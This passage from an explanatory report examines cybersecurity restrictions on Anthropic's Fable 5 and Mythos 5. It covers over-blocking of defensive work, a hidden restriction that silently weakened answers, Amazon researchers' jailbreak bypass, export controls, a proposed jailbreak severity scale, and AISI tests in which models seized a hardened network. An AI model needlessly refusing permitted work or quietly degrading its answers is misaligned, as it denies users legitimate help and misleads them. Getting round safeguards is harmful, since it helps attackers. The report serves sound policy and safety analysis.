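| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block for everyone until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
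| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Often allow, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Under the comparison test, the second row shows the clearest loss to defenders. A penetration tester with her client's written permission can't use Fable 5 for her main work, although the underlying model is capable of it. Anthropic openly accepts this loss because it can't yet tell her apart from a criminal. Glasswing partners with Mythos 5 avoid much of the problem, so the loss falls mainly on defenders who aren't on Anthropic's list.

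The last row is more troubling because the classifiers sometimes block work they are supposed to allow. Anthropic counts log analysis, incident response and studying malware as benign. Yet Fable was reportedly among the models that refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack log in July, and Claude refused to examine JFrog's baited file.

Fable 5 initially had another restriction, hidden from users, that made it give worse answers when they asked for help training leading AI models, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. After a strong backlash, Anthropic quickly agreed to tell these users that it was switching them to Opus 4.8. The restriction didn't concern hacking, but silent weakening would be particularly dangerous in security work. A team that gets a deliberately poor review of its code may think the code is safe, when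 a refusal would have made it clear that the team needed another tool.

### The Amazon bypass and the export controls

Shortly after the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the government placed export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

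Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the bypass with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block it. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier would handle new techniques. The change also made Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic wants to allow debugging.

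On 26 June, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

The bypass was a failure of the restriction. A public version of the model without classifiers would have found the same vulnerabilities for anyone who asked. The restriction itself causes the additional false alarms, and they add a weakness when they stop someone from fixing insecure code.

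The suspension is harder to classify. For nearly three weeks, Fable 5's users lost a tool that some presumably used to protect their systems. Defenders with Mythos 5 also lost access, for at least two weeks, even though the bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards. However, a government that acted over a narrow bypass would hardly have allowed an unrestricted public release. The classifiers therefore probably didn't cause users to lose access they would otherwise have kept, and they may be the only reason the public had the model.

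But the loss does show a risk of making access to a model depend on its safeguards appearing to hold. Someone who wanted to deprive defenders of a model might only need to publicise a bypass at a bad moment, even one that gave attackers nothing useful. Nothing suggests that anyone had this aim in June. The risk would be smaller if governments and companies agreed on how to recognise a minor bypass, and if a developer could cut off one group of users without cutting off all of them.

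### Disagreement over severity

Anthropic considers the Amazon bypass minor. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique only got past the classifiers' safety margin, where they had been blocking routine defensive work as a precaution.

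These comparisons are good evidence that the specific results were harmless, but weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers may have stopped after a few examples and the same prompts might have revealed more serious flaws in other software. The strength of the comparisons also depends on how Anthropic tested the weaker models, since a model can recognise a flaw more easily when it is shown the right piece of code than when it has to search a whole program. An independent security researcher would need Amazon's prompts and the affected code to check the comparisons.

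The government's actions implied a much more serious view, at least at first. It lifted the controls once the new classifier was ready, but this doesn't show whether it had come to agree with Anthropic about the original bypass or was satisfied only with the repair. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of the government testers' view, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole.

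Neither company is neutral about how serious the bypass was, because Anthropic wanted its product back on sale and Amazon is one of the partners helping it write a standard for rating jailbreaks. Understanding AI, which had no part in the dispute, thought Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, but that doesn't establish how serious the bypass was.

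### Four criteria for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common scale, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | Works for one narrow target | Works for many kinds of attack |
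| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Already widely known |

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Anthropic says much weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did in the Amazon bypass. If so, the bypass would presumably be rated CJS-0.

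Adding the scores can give a minor jailbreak a higher total than a dangerous one. Suppose each of the four criteria runs from 0 to 4. A famous, easy and broad jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret and difficult one that reveals a catastrophic flaw in widely used software could score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. To deal with this, the draft lets assessors raise the final level, but never lower it, when the result is especially dangerous. This is sensible, but it means the most important cases will depend on judgement rather than the formula.

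The scale also measures only what attackers gain from a failed restriction, not harm to the model's legitimate users. The Hades bait would get no score, because it makes a model refuse and unlocks nothing. The scale doesn't measure harm caused by a fix either. A developer could fix a CJS-0 jailbreak with a classifier that blocks thousands of harmless debugging requests, and only the improvement would be recorded. A fuller standard would rate both the bypass and the developer's response to it.

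Developers can at least correct an overly strict classifier on a hosted model. In a separate post, Anthropic describes rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retraining it to allow more beneficial work. The company checked that the new version would still generally trigger on dangerous requests.

### A moving baseline

Under its capability-gain criterion, Anthropic compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same discovery would score zero today because ordinary scanners can detect the flaw.

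Open-weight models are quickly raising this baseline. In November tests by the AI evaluation company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of the tasks in attacks on two simulated corporate networks. Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, available only to trusted partners, completed 81%. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* puts the cost of an attack at $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, compared with $17 to $46 with an OpenAI model it calls GPT-6-Sol. If an open model is nearly as good and much cheaper, restricting the closed one does less to stop attackers. It also hurts defenders less, since those without special access can use the open model too.

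The best closed models may still be far ahead on harder targets. In December, AISI reported tests on a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted path through it. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

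AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so its results indicate what a universal jailbreak might give an attacker, but not how hard one would be to find. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No one was watching the network, and a mistake in its router let the models reach protected systems more directly than the designers intended. Still, a bypass that unlocked this level of skill would be far more serious than the one that led to Fable 5's suspension, since no weaker model could do the same work.
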